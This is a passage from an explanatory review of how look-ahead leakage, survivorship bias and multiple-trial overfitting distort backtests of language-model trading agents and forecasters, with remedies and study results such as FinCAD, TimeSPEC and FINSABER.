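Later information can reach a simulated decision through what the model learned in training or through the data the simulator supplies, and each route needs its own remedies. Even if a model learned nothing about 2022 in training, the simulator can still give it a headline from that year too early. A model that did learn about 2022 can see a correctly timed headline and recall what happened next.

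### Testing after the cutoff

Testing a model on events after its training cutoff keeps memory out of the results only if researchers know where the training data end. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that stated cutoffs are too unreliable for this. Developers publish them to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may also apply only to the main training text, and not to the user feedback that developers collect afterwards to improve the model's replies.

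The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, had a stated cutoff of October 2023. Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it did not identify a specific meeting. It gave the correct date, 15 November, after they added a system prompt saying that its knowledge ended in November 2023. The meeting became public only on 8 November. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove leakage, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

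Starting the test at the model's release date is safer, since most developers don't change a version after releasing it. For this version of GPT-4o, that would have meant losing ten months of test data. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise, though they note that developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so waiting for the release date loses less data. Jia found that most models' recall of market moves ends before the stated cutoff, which suggests that the buffer is often unnecessary, but recall of other events may extend later.

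Even with a reliable starting date, post-cutoff periods are short. The other remedies for memory try to make older periods usable.

### Hiding names and telling the model to forget

Wang's benchmark includes blind runs, which hide companies behind aliases. In these runs, the simulator also replaces dates with day numbers and rescales every share price to start at 100. It masks well-known people and products in the headlines and rescales per-share dollar amounts, so an analyst's price target stays the same percentage above or below the share price without revealing the original price.

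Models can often identify a masked company from a long text, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues found with earnings calls. Wang therefore recommends reporting what a model remembers next to its scores, instead of assuming that a blind run removes the memory.

Hiding names may also make a backtest less informative. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) had 11 models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They ranked the models by Sharpe ratio for 2010–2020 and again for 2025, which was after every model's stated cutoff. Hiding names lowered the average rank correlation between the two periods from 0.78 to 0.55. It should have risen if hiding names removed the effect of memory and did no other harm. A stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered the correlation to 0.48. One year of returns from 11 models is noisy evidence, but the results give no sign that either remedy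 helped.

Such instructions also assume that a model can place facts in time. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to put facts from their training data in chronological order. When the models first had to select the relevant facts, most failures came from the selection. GPT-5 made no mistakes at medium or high reasoning effort. However, GPT-5's answers in the test by Qian and colleagues showed that the ability to order facts doesn't by itself stop a model from using later information.

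### Models trained only on earlier text

A more thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each test period, using only text from before that period. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this for every year from 1999 to 2024 in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, with two kinds of small model, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. They had little dated text from before 2000, so they trained the first ChronoBERT on the same 7 billion tokens more than 70 times.

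Each ChronoBERT model was checked for leaks by having it name the winners of American presidential elections. No model correctly named a future president who had not already held the office. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1999 model also named Roosevelt as the winner in 1992, an election before its cutoff. Wrong answers about later elections may therefore be due to poor knowledge as well as clean data.

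He and colleagues then used the models to trade on news from 2008 to July 2023. ChronoBERT converted each day's headlines about a company into a list of numbers, which a regression fitted to earlier months used to forecast the next day's return. Buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and betting against the tenth with the lowest gave a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1, an ordinary model about 54 times as large, gave 4.90, which was not significantly different. He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead leakage was modest in this task. The result may not apply to trading agents, because the regression made the forecasts here. Llama therefore had less opportunity to use remembered outcomes than if it had chosen the trades itself.

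In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve larger models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and took about 2,000 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre chip.

Teaching these models to follow instructions created another risk of leakage, because the usual training examples come from people or models that know what happened later. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's documents, using only words from the source document or a fixed list of connecting words. A program then discarded any example that broke this rule.

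The models lose a great deal of ability. On MMLU, an exam with four possible answers per question, the versions trained to follow instructions score between 23% and 26%, about the same as guessing. Yan and colleagues trained them on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so a prompt describing 56 stocks and their news would probably not fit. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT, also acknowledges that the time limits reduce performance.

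Yan and colleagues use DatedGPT to measure leakage, not to replace leading models. They compare headline ratings from the previous year's model with ratings from the 2024 model. Trading on the previous year's model's ratings gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the 2024 model's, so most of the performance remained without later knowledge.

The 2024 model's ratings also helped predict returns after the researchers controlled for the 2013 model's ratings. Yan and colleagues attribute this to look-ahead leakage, but a second capable model's rating of the same headline can add information even if that model hasn't memorized the outcome. The 2024 model also scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on general language tests. The comparison may therefore overstate the effect of leakage.

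### Subtracting what the model recalls

Li, Wang and Ma propose a method called FinCAD that works on an existing model. Before choosing each token of its reply, a language model gives every possible token a score. FinCAD obtains two sets of scores, one from the normal trading prompt and one from a prompt that asks the model to recall the outcome without any market data. It then combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with data − a × score from recall

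Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when given the data, but scores them at 3 and 0 from recall alone. If these are the only options, it would choose "buy" 73% of the time without the adjustment. With a set to 0.5, each adjusted score is 1.5 times the score with the data minus 0.5 times the score from recall. Both options then score 1.5, so the model no longer prefers buying.

FinCAD sets a separately for each stock and date. It checks how confidently the model completes a sentence about whether the stock rose or fell after that date, and subtracts more when the model is unusually confident compared with other dates for the same stock. This is meant to distinguish memory of a particular outcome from a general belief that, say, Nvidia is a strong company.

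In tests on five large companies, FinCAD lowered the final portfolio value of Qwen2.5-14B by 45% on average for 2010–2020, but raised it by 2% for 2025. In the 2010–2020 backtest on Nvidia shares, $100,000 grew to $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. FinCAD also made the rankings of the 11 models in the two periods more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.85. This improvement disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B.

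A lower return doesn't prove that FinCAD removed only memory. For two smaller companies, it changed the final portfolio values for 2025 by 10% to 16% with the two models that the paper reports in most detail, although neither model should have had any memory of that year. It also lowered one model's score on a school mathematics test by 21 percentage points, though the other four models' average scores on general tests changed little. FinCAD requires access to the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide, and Li, Wang and Ma tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

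### Checking the date of each claim

A third approach checks the reasons that a model gives. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* presents a system called TimeSPEC, which works as follows:

1. The model searches for material from before the simulated date, then drafts a forecast and its reasons.
2. The system splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public, unless the type of claim already settles the question.
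3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the system checks in the same way.
4. The model makes its final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the approved claims.

To measure leakage, the researchers estimated how much each claim moved the forecast, then calculated what share of this total influence came from claims that were too recent. They tested Qwen3.5-35B on questions whose answers it could have memorized:

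| Method | Influence from leaked claims | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| Instruction and a review by the model itself | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Search with a date filter | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

TimeSPEC kept most of the improvement in accuracy that came from searching and removed most of the detected leakage.

Performance fell more with TimeSPEC when the model ranked shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, a period that included the start of the pandemic. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the actual ones when it was only told to respect the date, but 0.23 with TimeSPEC. Accuracy hardly changed for forecasts of Supreme Court rulings, which depend mainly on earlier law.

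The paper describes the lower stock-ranking score as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. This gives TimeSPEC too much credit, because 12% of the influence still came from leaked claims. The same model also writes the final forecast with its memory intact, so it could cite only facts from 2019 and still rank a company first because of what it memorized about 2020. Checking the claims also requires extra searches and model calls for every forecast.

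### News at the right minute

These remedies for memory don't correct a simulator that supplies news too early. Wang measured the effect of this error with a simple trading rule that needs no language model. When a headline reports better-than-expected earnings or a raised outlook, the rule buys the company's shares and holds them for a day. After the opposite news, it bets that the shares will fall.

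Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 16:00, the company reports good earnings at 16:05, and the shares open at $104 the next morning. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they let a trading rule buy at $100 and credit it with the 4% rise. An investor who read the headline would have had to pay about $104 at the next open.

Wang ran the rule on the 2026 data in both ways. Returns are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

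| Timing | Trades | Average return per trade | Average for headlines after the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| News matched by date, trades from close to close | 444 | +32.0 | +103.0 |
| News shown at its publication time, trades from the next open | 458 | −6.7 | −8.3 |

The apparent profit came from the 178 headlines published after the close. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the other trades in the first row lost about 15 basis points on average, so the rule could not generally profit from news.

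The two rows differ both in when the news appears and in the price at which the rule trades. Wang separated these effects by giving agents the evening's headlines early but still making them trade at the next open. Their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than with correctly timed news (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9). Trading at the next open removed most of the benefit of seeing the news early, because the price had already reacted.

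Wang's simulator handles uncertain publication times cautiously. If a headline has a date but no time, the simulator treats it as published at the end of that day. If the time zone is missing, the simulator assumes New York time, so a headline recorded in universal time appears a few hours late instead of early.

### Accounts and web pages that change

A record with the correct date can still leak later information if someone has since changed its contents. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures. An agent simulated in early 2001 could therefore see corrected earnings that Enron had not yet published, and avoid a company that looked healthy to investors at the time. To prevent this, a database must keep every version of a figure and the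 date each became public.

Web searches have the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers often use an ordinary search engine's date filter to limit an agent to pages dated before the simulated decision. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 settled forecasting questions, with roughly 90 to 100 pages per question. A language model judged whether each page revealed later information. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

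Some of the pages had changed since their listed date. Others were old articles surrounded by new links. One article from 2016 appeared next to a snippet about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered a question about whether such a launch would happen. Missing information can also reveal an answer. A timeline of US-Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war suggests that there was none.

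The leaks made the forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer, the model's average squared error was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. Almost all of the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from later information. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, which may have affected the size of the difference.

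The order of search results can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The pages may have been old, but the search engine ranked them using later information.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of the web from the simulated date. These copies exclude later edits, but a modern search engine could still rank pages higher if their topics became important afterwards. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with older models or simple word counts, though the results would probably be less useful.

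Deleting pages that contain later information doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it can make the test too easy. An earlier version of a deleted page might have misled a forecaster at the time.

### Testing the simulator itself

Wang's benchmark includes a test for leaks in the simulator. The test makes three copies of the market and replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen cut day with random ones. It then replays the agent's saved replies in each copy, which takes little compute because the language model doesn't run again. Every prompt up to the cut must be identical to the original, character for character. If one differs, information from after the cut must have reached it.

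To see whether the test works, Wang deliberately added four kinds of leak to the simulator:

- It matched news by calendar date.
- It included each stock's return for the next day in the prompt.
- It read headline times as four hours too early.
- It dated one headline in twenty three days too early.

Wang tried each of the four kinds of leak in 12 saved runs. With cut days placed 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, the test caught only 36 of the 48 cases. The 12 cases it missed were the first three kinds of leak in the four runs from 2026.

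The test missed leaks because the agents decided only every fifth trading day. Suppose an agent decides after Friday's close and a leak lets it read Friday evening's news. If the cut is the following Tuesday, that news is the same in every copy, so Friday's prompt doesn't change. If the cut is the previous Tuesday, the test doesn't check Friday's prompt because it comes after the cut. Only a cut on Friday reveals the leak. With three cuts placed at random, the chance that none falls on a decision day is 0.8³, or about 51%. When Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the test caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the correct simulator.

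Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, formally defines what such a test checks. A simulation is free of look-ahead if changing any data that become available after a decision leaves that decision unchanged. The idea comes from computer security, where a program must not let secret inputs affect its public outputs, and a backtest's future data correspond to those secret inputs.

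Fonseca proves that no program can determine, for every possible simulator, whether it leaks later information. The proof uses a simulator that releases a future price early only if some other program eventually stops running. Deciding whether this simulator leaks would require deciding whether the other program ever stops, which is impossible in general. But the problem is solvable if each figure becomes available on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the data.

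For simulators of this kind, Fonseca built a checker that examines the steps of the calculation instead of running it on altered data. It records when the latest input to each decision became available. If a program averages prices for a whole year and labels the result "January", the checker still treats the average as information from December.

The checker caught all 33 leaks in a set of deliberately difficult examples. A test that altered future data and checked whether the decisions changed missed 18 of them, some because the leak fell between the dates it sampled. But the checker also rejected 15 of 20 clean examples, including ones that subtracted a future value from itself and so didn't depend on it, while the altered-data test rejected none. A researcher could use the checker to find suspicious steps and then inspect those by hand.

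Both methods rely on the dates in the data. If a file lists Enron's corrected earnings under the date of the original report, the corrected figures appear before the cut in every copy, so Wang's test passes. Neither method can detect whether a model remembers later events from its training. Wang's test reuses saved replies, and Fonseca notes that inspecting the code can't rule out this kind of leakage.

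### Which remedies close which route

A backtest needs at least one remedy for memory and several for the data:

| Remedy | Route it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the test after the model's release | Closes memory | Errors in the data |
| Training a model only on earlier text | Closes memory if the text is dated correctly | Errors in the data; the model is also much weaker |
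| Hiding names and dates | Reduces memory | Companies that the model recognises anyway |
| Telling the model to forget | Unreliable against memory | Most of what the model remembers |
| Subtracting recalled outcomes | Reduces memory | Memories that the recall prompt doesn't bring out |
| Checking the date of each claim | Reduces leaks from memory and search | Hindsight that the model doesn't state |
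| Showing news at its publication time and trading afterwards | Closes early news | Wrong timestamps |
| Keeping the original versions of accounts | Closes later corrections | Wrong publication dates |
| Searching saved copies of the web | Closes later edits | Rankings based on later knowledge |
| Randomising the future and replaying | Detects errors in the simulator | Wrong dates in the data, and memory |

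## What does a test lose when failed companies and unreported events are missing?

Suppose that five companies traded on a stock exchange in 2020, and that by 2026 their shares had returned 60%, 30%, 10%, −20% and −100%, the last because the company went bankrupt. An investor who put the same amount into each lost 4% overall. A researcher who downloads a list of companies still trading in 2026 finds only the first four, which returned 20% on average. If the researcher keeps only the two that are now largest, which are also the two that grew most, the average is 45%.

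An agent that picks at random from the four survivors will appear to earn about 20%. This happens even if the agent has no memory of the period and sees no news early, because the list depends on what happened later. Comparing the agent with a portfolio of every company on the list removes part of this survivorship bias. But an agent that tends to buy shares after a steep fall will still look too good, because the companies that kept falling until they failed are missing.

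### How large the bias is among investment funds

The classic measurements of survivorship bias come from mutual funds. Management companies tend to close poor funds or merge them into better ones, and many databases then drop them. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) avoided this by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and working out what investors received when a fund merged.

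Of 188 larger American share funds, 42 had merged into others by the end of 1993. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001) reports that the surviving funds had an average alpha of −0.13% a year, and the merged funds −2.88%. The average for all 188 was therefore about −0.74%. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that fund managers had roughly matched the market. Elton and his co-authors put survivorship bias at 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on the length of the sample.

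*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart et al., 2002) studied 2,071 funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 disappeared. Excluding funds that disappeared overstated average annual returns by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The paper's explanation is that a fund usually closes after several poor years, not one. Longer samples include more early years, and funds that did poorly in those years have had more time to close and drop out of the data.

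A database that lists every failed fund can still be biased if it lacks their returns. Elton and colleagues examined one whose title included the words "Survivor Bias Free". It had no monthly returns for 51 of 154 small funds, and 50 of those 51 had merged or closed. Using only the funds with monthly returns would have overstated the average alpha by about 0.36 points a year. A stock backtest has the same problem if it includes the names of bankrupt companies but not their final losses.

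Missing funds can also make past winners seem likely to win again, as Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, repeated their simulation, which starts with 600 funds that have no skill but differ in risk. It removes the worst 10% each year, leaving 393 after four years. Risky funds have more extreme results, so the risky funds that survive are mostly the ones that got lucky. A high return in one year then suggests a fund is risky, and a risky survivor probably did well in the other years too.

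In actual fund data, Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out funds that had disappeared made winning funds look less likely to keep winning. A fund that has a bad year may stay in such a sample only if it recovers, which makes losers look like future winners. Researchers therefore can't correct for survivorship by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

### Stock lists in agent tests

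The effect can be much larger for a short list of stocks. Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, uses 56 of today's large companies in all three of its periods. Wang compared the return from holding equal amounts of all 56 with that of a fund that tracks the S&P 500:

| Period | S&P 500 fund | The 56 stocks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +40.1% | +22.9 points |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −12.4% | +6.2 points |
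| 2026 | +12.1% | +11.4% | −0.7 points |

Wang attributes the 2020 gap to choosing companies that stayed large. The gap shrinks as the test period approaches the date of the list, which fits this explanation. Part of the gap may instead arise because the index fund puts more money into larger companies and the comparison portfolio doesn't. Holding the companies that were largest at the start of 2020 would be a cleaner comparison.

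An agent that chose at random from this list in 2020 and stayed fully invested would probably have beaten the index by a wide margin. Wang therefore also compares each decision with the same decision on a random stock from the same sector on the same day. Those stocks come from the same list, so they share its advantage. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile against them, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill.

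The early agents traded only a few famous stocks, such as Tesla and Amazon. Li and colleagues, who test two of these agents in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, point out that such companies are famous partly because their shares did well. Between 2004 and 2024, buying and holding returned an average of 38% a year for Tesla (from when its data begin), 24% for Netflix, 16% for Amazon and 11% for Microsoft. Stocks drawn at random from the S&P 500 averaged 6.7%.

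Shares in well-known companies can still fall over a few months. Tesla and Amazon both fell during FinMem's original test, so a rising share price can't explain the agent's reported profit on Tesla. The narrow choice of stocks still matters because results on five well-known companies provide little evidence of how an agent would handle an obscure or failing one.

### Rerunning the published agents

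Li and colleagues first repeated FinMem's original six-month test with two OpenAI models. These are the Sharpe ratios:

| Run | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as first reported | 2.68 | 2.02 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 1.70 | 0.30 | −0.55 |
| FinMem with GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.97 | 0.79 |
| Buy and hold | −0.34 | 1.33 | −0.46 | 0.97 |

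FinMem's return on Tesla fell from the reported 62% to 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o, though both still beat holding the shares. The earlier studies didn't report their exact trading costs and risk-free rates, so Li and colleagues chose their own, but this is unlikely to account for such a large drop. Every run covered the same days, so market conditions can't explain the drop either. The agent must have made different trades. The two new runs also differ by about 1.3 on both Amazon and Microsoft.

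Li and colleagues also argue that adding two months to the test reverses some results. On Microsoft, FinMem's return went from a gain of 23% to a loss of 22%. However, the second figure comes from the FinCon study, which ran FinMem again to compare it with its own agent. For the extra months alone to explain the change, FinMem would have had to lose about 37% in that time, while Microsoft's shares rose by about 9%. The two runs had probably diverged well before then, so the comparison also shows how hard the original result is to reproduce.

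### Two decades with the failures included

To test agents on a fairer sample, Li and colleagues built a backtesting framework called FINSABER. Its data include share prices, news and company filings from 2000 to 2024, and its tests run from 2004 to 2024. At the start of each year, it lists the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that the exchange later delisted (removed from trading). A selection rule chooses stocks from this list, and each trading strategy trades every chosen stock separately for a year. The scores are averages over all the stocks and years.

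The simplest selection rule draws five stocks at random each year, which produced 91 companies in all. Another picks recent winners, based on returns over about the previous five months, excluding the latest month. The test compared FinMem and FinAgent, both running on GPT-4o-mini, with 13 other strategies. One was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts a price from its own recent movements.

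| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, random stocks | Annual return, random stocks | Sharpe ratio, recent winners | Annual return, recent winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.315 | 6.7% | 0.384 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.255 | 6.9% | 0.542 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.094 | 4.5% | 0.104 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.253 | −0.1% | 0.025 | 3.6% |

On random stocks, both agents did significantly worse than buying and holding. Li and colleagues had not tuned the simple rules for each period, so the agents didn't lose to strategies fitted to the same data. On recent winners, FinAgent had the highest return of all 15 strategies, but its returns swung so much that its Sharpe ratio was low.

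Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, which Li and colleagues interpret as a lack of skill. That interpretation is too strong for FinAgent. Its estimated alpha on recent winners was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35, which implies a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either considerable skill or considerable harm. The comparison with buying and holding is better evidence against the agents.

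The study also concludes that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratio was −0.38 for FinAgent, −0.97 for FinMem and −0.28 for buying and holding. But 2008 was the only such year in the study, so the conclusion about falling markets depends on a single crisis.

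A broad test of this kind isn't especially expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that all the runs with systematic stock selection cost about $700 in model fees, although newer or larger models could cost far more.

### Why did memory not rescue the agents?

GPT-4o-mini's training data probably covered most of the years in the test. Li and colleagues argue that any leakage would have helped the agents, so the agents' failure to beat simple strategies is even stronger evidence against them.

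This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because memory can also mislead a model, as Glasserman and Lin found. There may also have been little useful memory. Even the larger GPT-4o recalled little about smaller companies' share prices, and a random member of the S&P 500 in 2006 may be a company that few people write about today. By contrast, the agents in *Profit Mirage*, which did much better before the cutoff, traded Nasdaq-100 stocks. Testing on large, recent and heavily covered companies may therefore inflate a score through both survivorship and memory, and a broader list would reduce both effects.

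The result also comes from a two-decade test of two agent designs running only on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Li and colleagues say that larger models don't reliably do better, but they compared it directly with GPT-4o on only four stocks over six months, which is too little to predict how a model from late 2026 would do.

FINSABER broadens the sample but doesn't correct for the number of trials. Its 15 strategies and four selection rules make 60 combinations, and the study calculates neither the Deflated Sharpe Ratio nor the probability of backtest overfitting. As a rough guide, the best of 60 independent strategies with no skill would, on average, have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 over twenty years. The missing correction matters little for the finding that two agents chosen in advance did poorly, but it would matter a lot if someone tuned an agent on FINSABER and reported the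 best version.

### Questions that give away their answers

Event forecasting has its own form of survivorship bias, because researchers can score a past question only if they already know the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test given in 2025 can include the question only if the answer is no. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore answer correctly without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

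When a dataset includes only questions that have already resolved, those with distant deadlines often reveal that their answer is yes. One dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included a question about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

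These shares limit the possible damage. If a model used the shortcut to answer a tenth of the questions perfectly, and those questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, its average squared error would fall by a tenth, for example from 0.20 to 0.18. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that models did this. They propose including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rule would exclude the Queen Elizabeth question until 2026 and the Sudan question until 2036.

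Writing questions from later news causes a larger distortion. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada have closed, but seldom that schools in Washington have stayed open, so questions based on these reports are mostly about things that happened. Companies that fail also drop out of the news. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company shut down in early 2025, a researcher who writes questions from later news is unlikely to include that one.

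The questions can also be oddly specific. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would give it a probability near zero, but the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call the estimate subjective. On such a test, good judgment can lower a model's score, and learning to say yes to strange details can raise it.

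To see how much the wording of a question reveals its answer, they trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and tested it on later ones, without any news articles. It can't have known the outcomes, yet it scored up to 80% on questions with four possible answers, where guessing would score 25%. The paper attributes the 80% result to yes-or-no questions in its main text and to multiple-choice questions in its appendix. When they generated new four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, the small model still scored 55%. On yes-or-no questions that people had posted on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%, where guessing would score 50%.

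Some researchers add a slightly altered copy of each question that has the opposite answer. This balances the yes and no answers, but the questions remain too specific. A more thorough solution is to write the questions before the outcomes exist. Part of ForecastBench does this with templates, such as whether a company's shares will close higher on one date than on another. The template produces a question for every company on its list, including those that later disappear from the news.

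## What changes when the agent itself searches for strategies?

In most of the tests described so far, a language model decides each trade. Other agents search for trading rules instead, repeatedly proposing a rule and backtesting it, often with nobody watching. By the time a researcher sees a Sharpe ratio, the agent may have run a hundred backtests and kept only the best result.

Both the Deflated Sharpe Ratio (DSR) and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) require information about the backtests that the agent discarded. A researcher who tries to remember them afterwards will probably miss some. According to *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018), researchers commonly hide, fail to track or underreport their trials, for reasons that range from negligence to fraud. A complete record is easier to keep with an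 agent, because each proposal has to go through a backtesting program that can log it automatically.

### A search that keeps its own log

Gencay built a system that works this way. The agent assembles each strategy from a fixed menu of tools and writes no code. One tool adds an input, such as a stock's return over the past 252 days. Others combine the inputs into a score and turn that score into a portfolio, for example by buying the highest-ranked stocks and betting against the lowest-ranked. None of the available inputs uses later data, and each strategy trades one day after the prices that produced its signal.

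The system checks every tool call immediately and returns any errors so the agent can correct them. With these checks, 99 of 100 proposals from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were valid. In a comparison without them, the system rejected all 60 proposals because they contained invalid names or settings.

The same backtesting program tests every valid proposal and records the result in the log. In the main experiments, the agent searched on data from 2017 to 2021 (the design period) and never saw results for 2022 to 2025 (the held-out period). The data covered 453 large American companies, but the strategies could trade only the 200 with the highest recent trading volume. The simulator charged for commissions, spreads, the effect of large orders on prices, and borrowing shares to bet against them.

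### Deflation does not catch leakage

Gencay also tested whether statistical corrections would catch look-ahead leakage if the menu didn't prevent it, by planting a strategy that used the next day's return as an input. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the held-out period, and its DSR was 1.00.

The DSR only tests whether luck could explain a result. Over five years, a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 is more than 75 standard errors above zero, so luck can't explain it, however many strategies someone tried. The hold-out didn't reveal the leak either, because the leak continued through the held-out years. Gencay reports that the strategy also passed the PBO test, which is expected when a strategy outperforms in every part of the data.

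Few people would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35, and Gencay presents it as a deliberately extreme counterexample. A smaller leak could do more harm because the result would look plausible. If a leak raised a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio to 2 over five years, its DSR after 100 trials would still be about 0.97, assuming the trials' Sharpe ratios vary no more than they would by chance.

### The search of 102 trials

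In the main search, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies. The system gave it a rotating set of 20 hints, such as to look for momentum or low-volatility stocks. The log contained 102 trials, including the benchmarks.

The best strategy combined unusual trading volume with the relative strength index, which compares a stock's recent gains with its recent losses. It profited when recent price moves reversed. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69 in the design period, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. For 102 trials, the DSR's threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 1.21, and the strategy's DSR was 0.86, below the usual standard of 0.95. In the held-out period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 (95% interval −0.80 to 1.14). It returned 4.7% over four years, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

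The threshold implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, barely more than the 0.45 that chance alone would produce over five years. The James–Stein estimator would therefore shrink the winner's ratio almost all the way to the trials' average. If that average were zero, the estimate of the winner's true ratio would be about 0.2. This is close to what the strategy went on to achieve, although one noisy result can't confirm the method.

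A buy-and-hold portfolio has a DSR of only 0.45 when calculated with the same log, but 0.99 when treated as a strategy chosen in advance. Gencay notes that nobody had searched for this benchmark, so the lower figure is too harsh. Still, the difference shows why a reader needs to know how a researcher found a strategy as well as what it returned.

Gencay repeated the search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, ran five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, and ran another search on 39 exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. The ETF search used 2007 to 2016 as the design period and 2017 to 2025 as the held-out period.

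| Search | Trials | Winner's design Sharpe | DSR | PBO | Held-out Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks | at least 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, stocks, five short searches | 18 each | not reported | 0.15–0.29 | not reported | 0.59–0.70 |
| GPT-4.1, ETFs | 20 | 0.37 | not reported | 0.80 | −0.23 |

None of the strategies passed Gencay's final test, which requires the 95% interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio to exclude zero. Over four years, a strategy needs a ratio of about 1 to pass. The fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.67 in those years and would probably have failed too. The winners of the five short searches did about as well as that fund, so their failure may reflect the short test period more than the quality of the strategies. Three of these winners were nearly identical, so the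 five provide less evidence than five separate results would.

The ETF test had nine held-out years, enough for the S&P 500 fund (0.85) and an equal mix of all 39 funds (0.71) to pass. The agent's strategy lost 21%. A portfolio with random weights gained 23%, so a profit on held-out data proves little by itself.

### Did the PBO predict the failures?

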